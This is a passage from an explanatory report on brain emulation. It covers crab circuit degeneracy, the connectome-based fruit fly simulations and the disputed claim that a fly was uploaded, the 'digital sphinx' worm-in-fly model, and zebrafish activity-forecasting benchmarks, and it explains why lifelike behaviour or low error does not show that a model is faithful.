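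Losing neuromodulators can disrupt the rhythm even at a normal temperature and acidity. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) sorted recordings from 426 crabs into 12 kinds of activity. In 141 of the crabs, researchers had cut or blocked the nerve that brings neuromodulators to the circuit. This lowered the probability of a regular rhythm by about 31 percentage points, but the effect varied widely between animals, and the temperature of the sea where they had lived did not explain the differences. As with the worm's peptides, a modeller could leave neuromodulators out of a model, fit it to recordings from intact animals, and not notice the omission until those chemicals changed.

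Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues also looked for signs that the rhythm was about to break down. The timing of the bursts became steadily more variable before breakdowns caused by acid, high potassium or the loss of neuromodulators. They found no such increase before breakdowns caused by heat or alkaline fluid. Monitoring an emulation for growing irregularity might likewise catch some failures and miss others.

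A model can pass a perturbation test under one condition and fail the same test under another. Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, built 36 models of the stomach circuit that all kept a normal rhythm from 10 to 25°C, and removed one current at a time. In one model, removing a particular potassium current wrecked the rhythm at 10°C but left it almost normal at 25°C. In another, removing a different potassium current slowed the rhythm at 10°C but silenced the circuit at 25°C. For most currents, about half the models responded differently at the two temperatures.

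These temperatures are close to those wild crabs experience, so the hidden differences can appear without extreme heat. Two changes together can expose them even if the circuit tolerates the first alone. Removing a current completely is a severe intervention, but Alonso and Marder also reduced currents in steps. These partial reductions, too, could have different effects at the two temperatures.

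### When wiring does not determine activity

The crab results raise a general question about connectomes: if researchers know the wiring of a network but not the properties of its neurons, how much can they predict? The problem can be written as

dxᵢ/dt = f(xᵢ, θᵢ) + Σⱼ h(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where xᵢ is the state of neuron i, θᵢ stands for its own electrical properties, f describes how it behaves alone, and h describes the effect of each neuron j that connects to it. A connectome tells the modeller which neurons to include in the sum. It does not supply θᵢ. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) analyses networks of this form. It concludes that when neurons with different properties behave alike in isolation, their responses to the same change are highly variable and unpredictable. Altering the connections without feedback is therefore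 an unreliable way to change such a network's rhythm.

Theoretical work offers a partial solution. As *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap Between Artificial and Cortical* summarises it, a fixed wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, but recordings from a small subset of neurons can show which one is correct.

A few recordings can do this because connected neurons carry information about one another. Suppose researchers can't record from a neuron that might be either A or B from the worked example, but they can record from a neuron Y that it excites. If they reduce the hidden neuron's input to 1 nanoamp and Y stops receiving spikes, the hidden neuron must be A. Recording only Y is enough, provided that the hidden neuron's input varies.

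Recording Y alone could not distinguish two hidden neurons, one of each type, if they received the same input and had equally strong connections to Y. Swapping them would leave Y's activity unchanged at every input. Researchers would have to record or silence one of the hidden neurons to find out which was which. The number of recordings needed therefore depends on the wiring, what the researchers already know about the cells, and how many conditions they test.

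The unknowns that matter most will also vary. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* finds that, in models of the stomach circuit, the rhythm is more robust to changes in the synapses than to changes in the neurons' own conductances. This is a problem for anyone who plans to start from a connectome, because a connectome doesn't include those conductances.

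Wiring can be more informative in other circuits. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) obtained useful predictions from a connectome-based model. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks* describes such models of the fly's visual system as accurate across dozens of experimental conditions, with only a handful of adjustable parameters. The stomach circuit, though tiny, may therefore be unusually hard to predict from its wiring.

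### Whether redundancy makes emulation easier

Degeneracy is also encouraging for emulation, because if many sets of parameters produce the right behaviour, modellers do not have to find the animal's exact set. Prinz and colleagues suggest that an animal may not need to fine-tune every synapse and conductance as long as the values are well balanced, and the same could apply to a model.

*Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times* (2025) describes a deep learning system that uses a neuron's spike times to estimate a few numbers that summarise its electrical behaviour. A second step generates many different sets of conductances that reproduce the spikes. A modeller could see where the resulting models disagree and choose the next experiment to distinguish between them.

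Evidence from real crabs also supports the encouraging view. Their conductances differ, yet Marder reports that they all cope remarkably well with large changes in their environment. Many sets of parameters are adequate for modelling a typical crab's stomach rhythm under ordinary conditions.

However, the share of acceptable parameter sets shrinks as the requirements grow. In the simulations by Prinz and colleagues, it fell from 20% to 2.2% when they required a realistic rhythm as well as the right firing order, and they tested only one condition. They note that requiring the circuits to work under different neuromodulators could reduce it further. Alonso and Marder found it virtually impossible to find temperature-robust circuits by choosing parameters at random. With an optimisation method, they found several solutions for every set of conductances they tried. Good solutions seem to be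 numerous but scattered among far more bad ones, so a modeller would still need data from many conditions to find them.

Redundancy also helps less when the aim is to copy one individual. Two crabs with the same rhythm at 11°C may fail in different ways at 31°C, and a faithful copy of one should fail as that crab would. A model with substitute parameters might instead behave like another healthy crab. This hardly matters for a stomach circuit, but it could matter a great deal for an emulated person, because people would trust the emulation based on how the original had behaved. If its parameters reproduced the original's behaviour only in ordinary situations, the emulation could react to stress or an unusual drug-like change in its chemistry as a different person would, even before learning had altered it.

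Deciding which parameter sets were acceptable would also be harder. Prinz and colleagues could check their circuits against 15 measurements from 99 lobsters. Nobody has a comparable list of measurements defining normal behaviour for a human brain, let alone for a particular person's brain in situations the person has never faced.

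## The fruit fly: a whole brain simulated from its wiring

An adult fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, has more than 400 times as many neurons as the roundworm, and it can walk, fly, court and learn. Researchers have come closer to emulating it than any other adult animal with a complete connectome.

The FlyWire Consortium completed the wiring map of an adult female fruit fly's brain in October 2024. The map contains 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Mineault (2026) writes in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that proofreading it took 33 person-years.

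Mineault also explains that a fly may be easier to model from its wiring than a mammal, because fly brains differ little between animals and their wiring determines much of what they do. For example, a ring of neurons in the fly's brain tracks the fly's direction because the connections move a spot of activity around the ring when the fly turns. In mammals, learning shapes much of what the cortex does. If Mineault is right, success with a fly is only weak evidence that the same method would work on a mammal.

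### One rule for every neuron

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much of the fly's behaviour they could predict from little more than the wiring. They simulated 127,400 neurons, which were all the proofread ones in their version of FlyWire. Every neuron in the model is the same leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and the neurons differ only in their connections:

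dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i and gᵢ is the input it is currently receiving. The input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage follows it with a slower time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The resting potential V_rest is −52 millivolts. At −45 millivolts the neuron fires, returns to rest and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. When neuron j fires, gᵢ changes 1.8 milliseconds later by the weight

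wⱼᵢ = (+1 or −1) × (number of synapses from j to i) × 0.275 millivolts

The sign depends on the sending neuron's neurotransmitter, which software had predicted from how its synapses look in the images. Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory and all others as excitatory. The excitatory group included the roughly 7% of neurons that probably release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which are neuromodulators.

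The model's time constants, voltages and delays come from earlier measurements and models of flies. The only number adjusted was the 0.275 millivolts, which was set so that when the fly's sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron used in feeding reached about 80% of its maximum rate.

A single synapse has little effect in this model. If a resting neuron receives one spike of weight w, its voltage rises by at most w × (τ/T)^(T/(T−τ)), or about 0.16w. For one synapse this is 0.043 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so about 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make the neuron fire, and more if their signals arrived at different times. Whether a signal spreads depends on how many active neurons converge on the same target, and the connectome contains that information.

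### Predicting feeding and grooming

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube-like mouthpart it feeds with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Shiu and colleagues chose this reflex because the mapped brain includes both the taste neurons and the motor neurons, so they could simulate the whole path from sensation to movement.

Activating the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every run. When the connection weights were shuffled at random, keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak connections, MN9 responded in only one of 100 shuffled versions. The response therefore depends on the fly's particular wiring. In the model, sugar on one side also activated the opposite side's MN9 more strongly, which fits the way real flies bend the proboscis towards food.

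The harder tests concerned the neurons between the sugar neurons and MN9. In the model, the researchers switched these neurons on, or silenced them while the sugar neurons were active, and recorded the effect on MN9. They counted a neuron as necessary if silencing it cut MN9's firing by more than 20%. They checked the predictions by using light to switch the same neurons on or off in real flies. For some cell types, they already had results from earlier experiments.

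| Prediction checked in real flies | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ten known feeding cell types respond to sugar | 10 of 10 |
| Activating each of those types triggers the movement | 8 of 10 |
| Five of those types are necessary for the response to sugar | 3 of 5 |
| In a wider screen, these types trigger the movement | 10 of 11 |
| In the same screen, these types do not | 91 of 95 |
| These neurons are necessary for the response to water | 5 of 6 |
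| These neurons are not necessary for the response to water | 4 of 5 |

Some of the model's predictions contradicted researchers' expectations. Taste neurons with the receptor Ir94e respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to it. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9 unless the sugar signal was strong. In the experiment, activating them made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water, but the flies still responded to a solution 20 times stronger. Bitter-sensing neurons blocked the response to both solutions, as the model had also predicted.

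Shiu and colleagues then applied the same model to grooming, without readjusting it. Activating touch-sensitive neurons in a fly's antennae makes the fly clean its antennae with its front legs. When the researchers activated 147 of these neurons in the model, it identified members of each cell type that earlier experiments had found to be important for the behaviour.

Two groups of antennal neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to a grooming neuron called aBN1, with 103 and 78 synapses respectively. The model also predicted that only JO-CE would activate aBN1 strongly, a difference not apparent from the synapse counts, and recordings from flies confirmed it. In the model, JO-F also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, and silencing those three let JO-F activate it. Nobody had tested this part of the explanation in a fly.

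### What the accuracy figure means

Futurism and Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* both give the model's accuracy as 95%. The paper gives 91%, based on 164 predictions that the researchers could compare with experiments. The 95% figure may come from the wider screen alone, where 101 of 106 predictions were correct.

The screen is easy to score well on because only 14 of the 106 cell types moved the proboscis when activated. A model that always predicted no movement would have been right 87% of the time. More informatively, the model correctly identified 10 of those 14 and wrongly predicted movement for only one other cell type. Without the screen, its accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84%.

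Nearly all of these predictions are about whether something happens, not how much. Shiu and colleagues say the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and prefer to interpret broad differences between conditions. The worm researchers' wiring-based model failed a stricter test, which was to predict the size of each neuron's response. The fly model's better score therefore does not show that the fly's wiring predicts neural activity better than the worm's does.

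The model is also not a copy of an individual fly. Its wiring comes from one female, but the experiments that tested its predictions used other flies. The predictions held in those flies because reflexes such as feeding are much the same in all flies. Checking whether the model reproduces anything the mapped fly had learned would need a different test.

### Where the model fails

Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. Real neurons often fire without any particular stimulus, and inhibition can reduce that activity.

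The model's incorrect starting activity probably explains its error with a cell type called Phantom. Activating Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, although Phantom is probably inhibitory. Phantom connects strongly to another inhibitory type, Scapula, which connects to Roundup, a neuron that drives MN9. Shiu and colleagues suggest that Phantom silences Scapula, allowing Roundup to fire. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so activating Phantom has no effect even though all the connections are present.

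A second failure resembles the problem with the worm's peptides. Activating the cell type Usnea triggers feeding in real flies, and silencing it prevents feeding, but the model predicted neither effect. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. When they reduced the activity of a gene that the cells need to make them, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Usnea therefore probably depends on neuropeptides, and adjusting the model's 0.275-millivolt parameter could not make up for their absence.

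Errors in the connection strengths did less damage. When the researchers raised or lowered all the weights by 30% and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell from 91% to 88% and 85%, respectively. Making inhibition 50% stronger or weaker had similarly small effects. But with the lower weights, the water-sensing neurons were much less able to activate MN9, so an error that has little effect on overall accuracy can still greatly weaken one pathway.

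Wrongly assigning which connections excite and which inhibit was a more serious error. Glutamate can do either in flies, and researchers cannot yet predict which it does at each connection in the brain. When Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always excites, bitter taste and the Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding in the model. In the wider screen, the false positive rate rose from 1% to 16%.

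These results bear on an argument among readers of *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. One reader pointed out that artificial neural networks often work after engineers delete connections or round off the weights, and suggested that brain copies would tolerate imperfections just as well. Another replied that rounding errors are mostly independent, while a missing signalling pathway changes the whole system in one direction. The fly model tolerated changes to its weights but lost an entire function when the researchers changed the sign of one neurotransmitter.

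Shiu and colleagues also left out the neurons' shapes, neurons that do not spike, hunger and other internal states, and gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), which FlyWire's images cannot show. The model's connection strengths are also fixed. It arguably falls short even of the minimal brain emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues define, because that requires diverse cell types and this model has only one kind of neuron, which can be either excitatory or inhibitory.

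### Training the missing numbers

Lappalainen and colleagues dealt with the missing numbers differently in their model of the fly's visual system. They kept the connections from the connectome and trained the unknown properties until the network could detect motion. The network has 64 cell types and tens of thousands of neurons, according to *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) by Eon Systems, a company that later used the model.

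The method assumes that evolution shaped the circuit to do the task well, so the values that work for the task will resemble the fly's own. Its advantage is that the network learns from the task and not from recordings of real neurons, so those recordings can serve as an independent test. The model predicted them well.

That test is essential because training brings back the problem seen in the crab's stomach circuit, where different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Shiu and colleagues cite a network trained on a task that has 734 free parameters, while their own model has one free parameter. The connectome does, however, limit how such parameters can act.

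The method also needs a clearly defined task, such as detecting motion, and nobody can write one down for a whole brain that has to feed, court, fight and escape. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* explains that the visual model repeats a template circuit based on many examples in the connectome, so it does not represent any particular fly. The model also leaves out the rest of the brain and the body.

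### Eon's virtual fly

In early March 2026, Eon Systems released a video showing a display of neural activity beside a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, is the company's head of engineering.

The fly's brain is mainly the 2024 model. Its body is NeuroMechFly, a simulation that other researchers had built from X-ray scans of a fly, with 87 independent joints. A physics engine calculates the forces and contacts. Eon Systems describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds, an interval that it says may be too slow for some behaviours:

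1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on the legs or proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates the touch-sensitive neurons of the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how this activity spreads.
3. The program reads a few output neurons and turns their activity into commands for the body.
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

Most of the output neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 controls forward speed, and antennal descending neurons start grooming. The motor neuron MN9 controls feeding. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which work in groups, and some activate others.

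The commands go to controllers that their developers had already trained to imitate how real flies move, so the brain model only has to signal "forward" or "left". The controller then computes how each leg should move. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this, but Eon's simulated fly includes none of them.

Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly an event in the virtual world drives a sensory neuron, and how sharply the body turns for a given firing rate. The brain model's firing rates are unreliable, and these choices can hide the errors. If the steering neurons fire at half the correct rate, for example, doubling the turning speed per spike makes the fly turn normally in the situation for which the engineers set the numbers, but it may not in others.

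The engineers use the model by Lappalainen and colleagues to calculate activity in the fly's visual system and feed that activity into the brain model, but they call the result "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour. According to Carboncopies Foundation, the flickering activity in the video comes from this visual model. A viewer would naturally assume instead that it shows the brain deciding what to do.

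Critics mainly objected that the video could not show whether the brain model worked. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome and made the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that a body with built-in balance and walking can turn badly timed signals into normal steps, and that the virtual world may be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment.

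Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus and a co-author of the visual model, told The Transmitter, in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu and colleagues had earlier run a similar control on the brain model without a body, and shuffling the weights almost always abolished the feeding response. This is evidence that the wiring matters for triggering at least one of the behaviours. Eon's account includes no such control for the complete fly, and the walking itself comes from the body's controllers.

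Outsiders could not easily run the comparison. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had released code for its brain model, which was based on the 2024 study, but not for the new part, the connection between brain and body. Published descriptions of that connection also differ. The Transmitter reports that Eon built it using deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, while Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and connections chosen by hand.

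Eon's technical account is much more cautious than its chief executive's announcement. It says the simulated fly does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour, and lists learning, hormones and most internal states among the missing parts. Shiu told The Transmitter that it was fair to say the model was not a full copy, and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, said publicly that he had advised against claiming an upload without very good evidence.

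Andregg argued in defence that uploading comes in levels. The essay replies that on this view the 2024 model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body, as was any other model that used a connectome. Grading models makes sense, but the grade has to depend on what people have tested. The Carboncopies Foundation proposes checking whether the model's compass neurons behave like a real fly's, and whether its activity changes with internal state as a real fly's does. The current brain model would probably fail the second test because it has no hunger or arousal.

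### Adding the nerve cord

FlyWire's map stops at the neck, so a modeller who wants to move the legs has to invent everything below it. Two newer connectomes include the nerve cord, one of them published in *Nature* in June 2026 by a team led from Harvard and Princeton. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports that, according to this map, local circuits near the body part involved often control a behaviour, with no single command centre in the brain. If so, a brain model connected to ready-made leg controllers lacks some of the circuitry that selects a behaviour, as well as the circuitry that carries it out.

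The second connectome, of a male fly, appeared in *Cell* on 3 September 2026, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier preprint, describes how the team made it. Seven electron microscopes imaged the tissue over 13 months, and proofreading took an estimated 44 person-years. The map contains 166,691 neurons in the brain and nerve cord, with the neck connection between them intact.

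The neck is a bottleneck between the brain and the nerve cord. Descending neurons carry signals from the brain to the cord, and ascending neurons carry signals back, including information from the body's senses. Berg and colleagues found that both kinds combine signals as well as relay them. Without the ascending signals, a simulated brain doesn't receive information about what its legs are doing.

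A simulated nerve cord can also replace some of the ready-made controllers. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator for fly walking*, simulated the nerve cord and activated descending neurons to see which ones made the leg motor neurons fire rhythmically. DNg100, a known command neuron for walking, had the strongest effect. The team then removed neurons from the simulated network until only a minimal rhythm-producing circuit of two excitatory neurons and one inhibitory neuron remained. The rhythm comes from the wiring and the neuron model, not from a controller trained to imitate a fly. Besides this rhythm, walking needs muscles, contact with the ground and feedback from the legs.

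Like FlyWire, the male connectome lacks synaptic weights and the neurons' electrical properties. It also has gaps that would affect a model. Berg and colleagues' software detected 312 million synaptic contacts, but only 40.1% of them, or about 125 million, join two proofread neurons. The others have at least one side on a fragment that nobody has assigned to a neuron. A single global constant like the one in the 2024 model could make up for these losses if they were even across the brain, but not if some types of neuron lost more contacts than others, which would leave their connections too weak. Roughly a fifth of the detected contacts are also wrong, and the software missed a similar share of the real ones.

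A connectome from one sex is also an incomplete template for the other. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) reports that the new map allows the first synapse-level comparison of male and female brains. Berg and colleagues found 262 cell types only in males, 69 only in females, and 114 that differ in shape between the sexes. These differences are concentrated in the higher brain centres, while the sensory and motor neurons are largely the same. A model built from FlyWire's female connectome could therefore reproduce the feeding reflex of both sexes and still lack the circuits for male courtship.

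### Flies that play video games

Within days of the release, people posted videos of the male fly's connectome apparently playing Doom, Minecraft and the rhythm game Beat Saber, or controlling a robot. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop, in which the simulated senses drive the connectome and the connectome drives the movement.

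In the Beat Saber demonstration, the system makes little use of its visual input, Mineault notes. The demonstration's author said that it was overtrained on one music track and did not work on others. A player that has learned a fixed sequence of movements can hit every target without looking.

Other projects train a flexible program to turn the connectome's activity into moves in the game. The program can learn to play from almost any network whose activity varies with the input, so a good score reveals little about the fly's wiring. Some projects use backpropagation, the standard training method for artificial neural networks, to send corrections back through the connectome. If the corrections change the connection strengths, the network keeps the fly's pattern of connections but loses the strengths estimated from the fly's synapse counts. In both cases Mineault considers the connectome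 irrelevant, although he welcomes the projects as a way to interest the public in the science.

One hobbyist project does include a return path from body to brain. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a simulation of all of the male fly's roughly 166,700 neurons, using the neuron parameters from the 2024 study. A webcam provides visual input, and the simulated motor neurons drive a small walking machine. Motion sensors on the machine send signals back to the simulated neurons for balance and leg position. According to the project's builder, two of the game-playing projects, DOOMFLY and Fly64, lack this return path.

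The project also shows that computing power is not the main obstacle for an animal this small. A consumer graphics card can simulate 20 milliseconds of the fly's activity in about 14 milliseconds. The connection to the body is again the weak point. The program combines the activity of the leg motor neurons into one speed for each side of the machine, so the machine's movements cannot show whether the simulated nerve cord would coordinate six legs.

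## A worm's wiring in a fly's body: why lifelike behaviour does not prove fidelity

About two weeks after Eon Systems announced its virtual fly, a group at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about another simulated fly that walks realistically but has a roundworm's connectome as its brain. The paper presents this hybrid as a warning that a model can behave like an animal even if its brain has nothing to do with that animal's. *eLife* published the preprint with three reviews on 17 August 2026.

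### How the sphinx walks

The brain is a network of the worm's 302 neurons. Most of these neurons do not spike, so each model neuron has a smoothly varying level of activity. The researchers set the strengths and signs of the connections from synapse counts and neurotransmitters, as in the 2024 fly model, and did not train them.

The body is a physics simulation of a fly. It has 42 motors that turn the joints of its six legs, and 148 sensors that measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast these change. The worm's 82 sensory neurons receive a fixed random mixture of these readings. A neuron that detects chemicals in a real worm might therefore receive information about the angle of a fly's leg.

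An artificial neural network converts the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the legs. The researchers trained only this part of the system, using deep reinforcement learning to adjust it until the simulated legs followed joint movements recorded from real flies.

The sphinx's joint movements and leg coordination were highly realistic. The worm's neurons also became active in a regular cycle, and a viewer could mistake them for the source of the walking rhythm. Brunton and colleagues attribute the cycle to the leg sensors, which send the network a repeating signal as the fly steps. They call the model biologically meaningless and note that a fly has more motor neurons controlling its legs than the worm has neurons in total.

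### How a trained layer can hide a meaningless brain

Let s be the sensor readings, B(s) the brain model's output, and T(s) the leg forces needed to walk. Ignoring the network's memory of earlier inputs, training searches for a decoder D such that

D(B(s)) = T(s)

Some D will satisfy this equation for any B that gives different outputs whenever the legs need different forces. Successful walking therefore shows only that the brain model passed on enough information about the legs for the decoder to learn which forces to apply.

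Suppose a leg needs a force of sin φ + cos φ, where φ is its position in the step cycle. In the animal, one neuron's activity follows sin φ, another's follows cos φ, and the muscle adds them. In the substitute brain, one neuron's activity follows sin φ + cos φ and the other's follows sin φ − cos φ. A decoder that uses only the first neuron's activity will produce exactly the force the leg needs.

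In the animal, silencing either neuron reduces the peak force from about 1.4 to 1, but in the substitute, silencing the first neuron stops the leg and silencing the second has no effect.

Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked as well as the worm's connectome. In reservoir computing, engineers already use fixed random networks this way and train only the output. But the paper reports no control experiment with a random network.

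### The reviewers' reservations

*eLife*'s editors called *The digital sphinx* valuable and the evidence solid for its basic claim that plausible movement does not by itself make a simulation biologically meaningful. The three reviewers supported this warning but wanted stronger evidence and a fuller description of the methods. The published version is the unrevised preprint.

One reviewer asked for a test of whether the fly still walked with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system in place of the connectome. The reviewer also wanted the warning to cover any model with many fitted parameters, however it was trained, and pointed out that copying a short stretch of behaviour may be easy.

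The other two reviewers questioned whether the worm's connectome was irrelevant. Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and flies walk with the help of rhythm-generating circuits, so the decoder may have used a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. The shuffled connectome would help settle this, because if the fly walked equally well with it, the worm's own circuits would be unlikely to explain the walking.

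Even if the worm's wiring supplies a useful rhythm, the model is not a copy of a fly's brain, so its lifelike behaviour still does not prove fidelity. But the result may not extend to every behaviour. One reviewer suspected that a worm's connectome would be much harder to adapt to visual navigation.

The same reviewer asked how the researchers could have detected the problem if they had used a fly's connectome and not known in advance that the model was wrong. The paper recommends connecting the model's inputs and outputs to the correct sensors and muscles and testing its predictions in experiments, but it does not specify which results would be good enough.

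### Forecasting a fish's brain activity

One option is to ignore the body and check whether the model predicts neural activity it was not trained on. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) provides a public benchmark for this using a larval zebrafish, the only vertebrate in which researchers can currently record the whole brain's activity cell by cell.

The researchers held a six-day-old fish's head still, left its tail free, and placed it in a virtual environment for about two hours. The fish experienced nine conditions, including moving patterns, flashes and darkness. A microscope scanned its brain every 0.914 seconds and recorded the glow of a calcium-sensitive protein. Software identified 71,721 probable neurons and extracted each one's activity at 7,879 points in time.

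A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of this activity and forecasts the next 32 frames, or 29 seconds, for every neuron. Its score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and recorded values. For eight conditions, the researchers used 70% of the data for training, 10% for choosing between models and 20% for testing. They used the ninth, called TAXIS, only for testing.

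They also made two simple baselines that need no training. One predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The other uses the neuron's average response to earlier showings of the same stimulus as its prediction.

Most models beat the baselines overall, but with four seconds of context, only 53 of 120 runs beat the stimulus baseline at the end of the forecast. The best model for this short context was a U-Net, a neural network that forecasts the microscope video directly and so can use information lost when software reduces each neuron to a single number. Its lead was largest for the next frame.

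With four minutes of context, four of the five models performed about equally well. One of them, Time-Mix, predicts each neuron's activity only from that neuron's own past activity. No neuron in this model affects any other, so it cannot be an emulation of a brain, yet it scored about as well as models that could combine information across neurons. A model can therefore score well on this benchmark without representing how the brain is connected.

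Another model, TiDE, performed poorly on TAXIS because it had learned to rely on information about the stimulus, and the TAXIS stimuli were unlike those in its training data.

AI systems have since written forecasting programs for the benchmark, ZAPBench. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) describe one that repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps exploring the versions with promising scores, and they report that it reaches expert-level performance. They distinguish improving a predictive model from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causes.

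### Why a low forecasting error can mislead

The benchmark's scoring method can favour an unrealistic model over a faithful one. Suppose a neuron is active (1) in a random 30% of frames and inactive (0) in the rest. A model that always predicts 0 has a mean error of 0.3. A perfect emulation would also be active in 30% of frames, but at different random moments from the real neuron. It would differ from the recording in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of frames, giving it a mean error of 0.42, which is worse than the score for always predicting 0.

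Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that mean error is a very limited measure, and suggest adding others that compare the statistical patterns of the activity. They also note that nobody knows what error a perfect forecaster would have, since some of the brain's activity is random. The recording tracks spiking only indirectly, through calcium, and at one frame every 0.9 seconds it is too slow to show whether a model gets the order of individual spikes right.

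To find out whether accurate forecasts come from the right mechanism, researchers need a brain whose mechanism they already know. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish that swims along with moving patterns, as real larvae do. They recorded 36 units of its neural circuit under four visual conditions, then tried to recover the circuit from the recordings, using the same kind of automated program search as Aygün and colleagues.

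Each model trained on three conditions. On new data from those conditions, the best program's error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods, but its performance fell sharply on the fourth condition. Its internal workings were also wrong. In the simulated fish, one group of units responds to input from an earlier stage of visual processing. The program made little use of that input and relied on connections within the group that do not exist in the simulated fish.

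The researchers then repeated the search with information about which units connect, but not how strongly. The best resulting program handled the new condition much better and recovered the correct pattern of excitation and inhibition. Its error in connection strength was less than a thirtieth of the unconstrained program's.

This is encouraging for emulation from connectomes, but the simulated fish is an easy case. The researchers could observe all 36 units without noise, and their hints also described how the circuit was organised. The wiring included every route by which one unit affected another. In the real worm, where some signals travel outside the synapses, refitting the connection strengths still gave a poor match.

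The simulated fish also revealed a problem with forecasting from past activity alone. When the researchers gave the true circuit its past activity but no visual input, its forecasts were worse than those of a baseline that assumed activity would stay the same. Without input, the circuit's activity settled down, while the fish went on seeing moving patterns. A correct model can therefore score badly on a benchmark that leaves out an important input. The researchers recommend judging models mainly on new kinds of stimulus or on perturbations, and giving them sensory neurons' activity as input.

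Adding the wiring to ZAPBench should let researchers test these ideas in a real brain. After the recording, the researchers imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope in enough detail to see its synapses. As of February 2026, they had not yet released its connectome.

### Perturbations and long runs

Switching neurons on or off is a more direct test of causes than forecasting is, but researchers can run only a sample of the possible tests. At the worm atlas's pace of one stimulation every 30 seconds, stimulating each of the fish's 71,721 neurons once would take 25 days, and stimulating every pair once would take more than 2,400 years. A model that passes at one temperature may also fail at another, as the crab's stomach circuit showed. The original animal has to be alive for these tests, so researchers cannot run new ones once they have sliced its brain to map the connectome.

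Long runs can reveal errors that accumulate. A next-frame test starts the model from real data each time, whereas a running emulation continues from its own output. *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior* (2025) reports an average next-step error below 0.02 in the predicted probability of a spike. It also reports that the model's activity neither died away nor grew out of control when it continued from its own predictions. An emulation needs this stability, but stability does not show that the model is accurate.

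Over longer periods, random differences will make even a good emulation diverge from the original, so testers would have to compare patterns of behaviour, such as learning, instead of exact movements. In one ZAPBench condition, the researchers changed how far each swimming movement carried the fish through the virtual scene, and the fish adjusted how hard it swam. An emulation with frozen weights might forecast the next half-minute well but never adapt as the fish did.

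### Choosing the level of detail for a human emulation

For a human emulation, testers could also use psychological tests. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose using a large set of tests to decide how much detail a model needs. Both work at the Carboncopies Foundation, and they assume from the start that human emulation will be possible.

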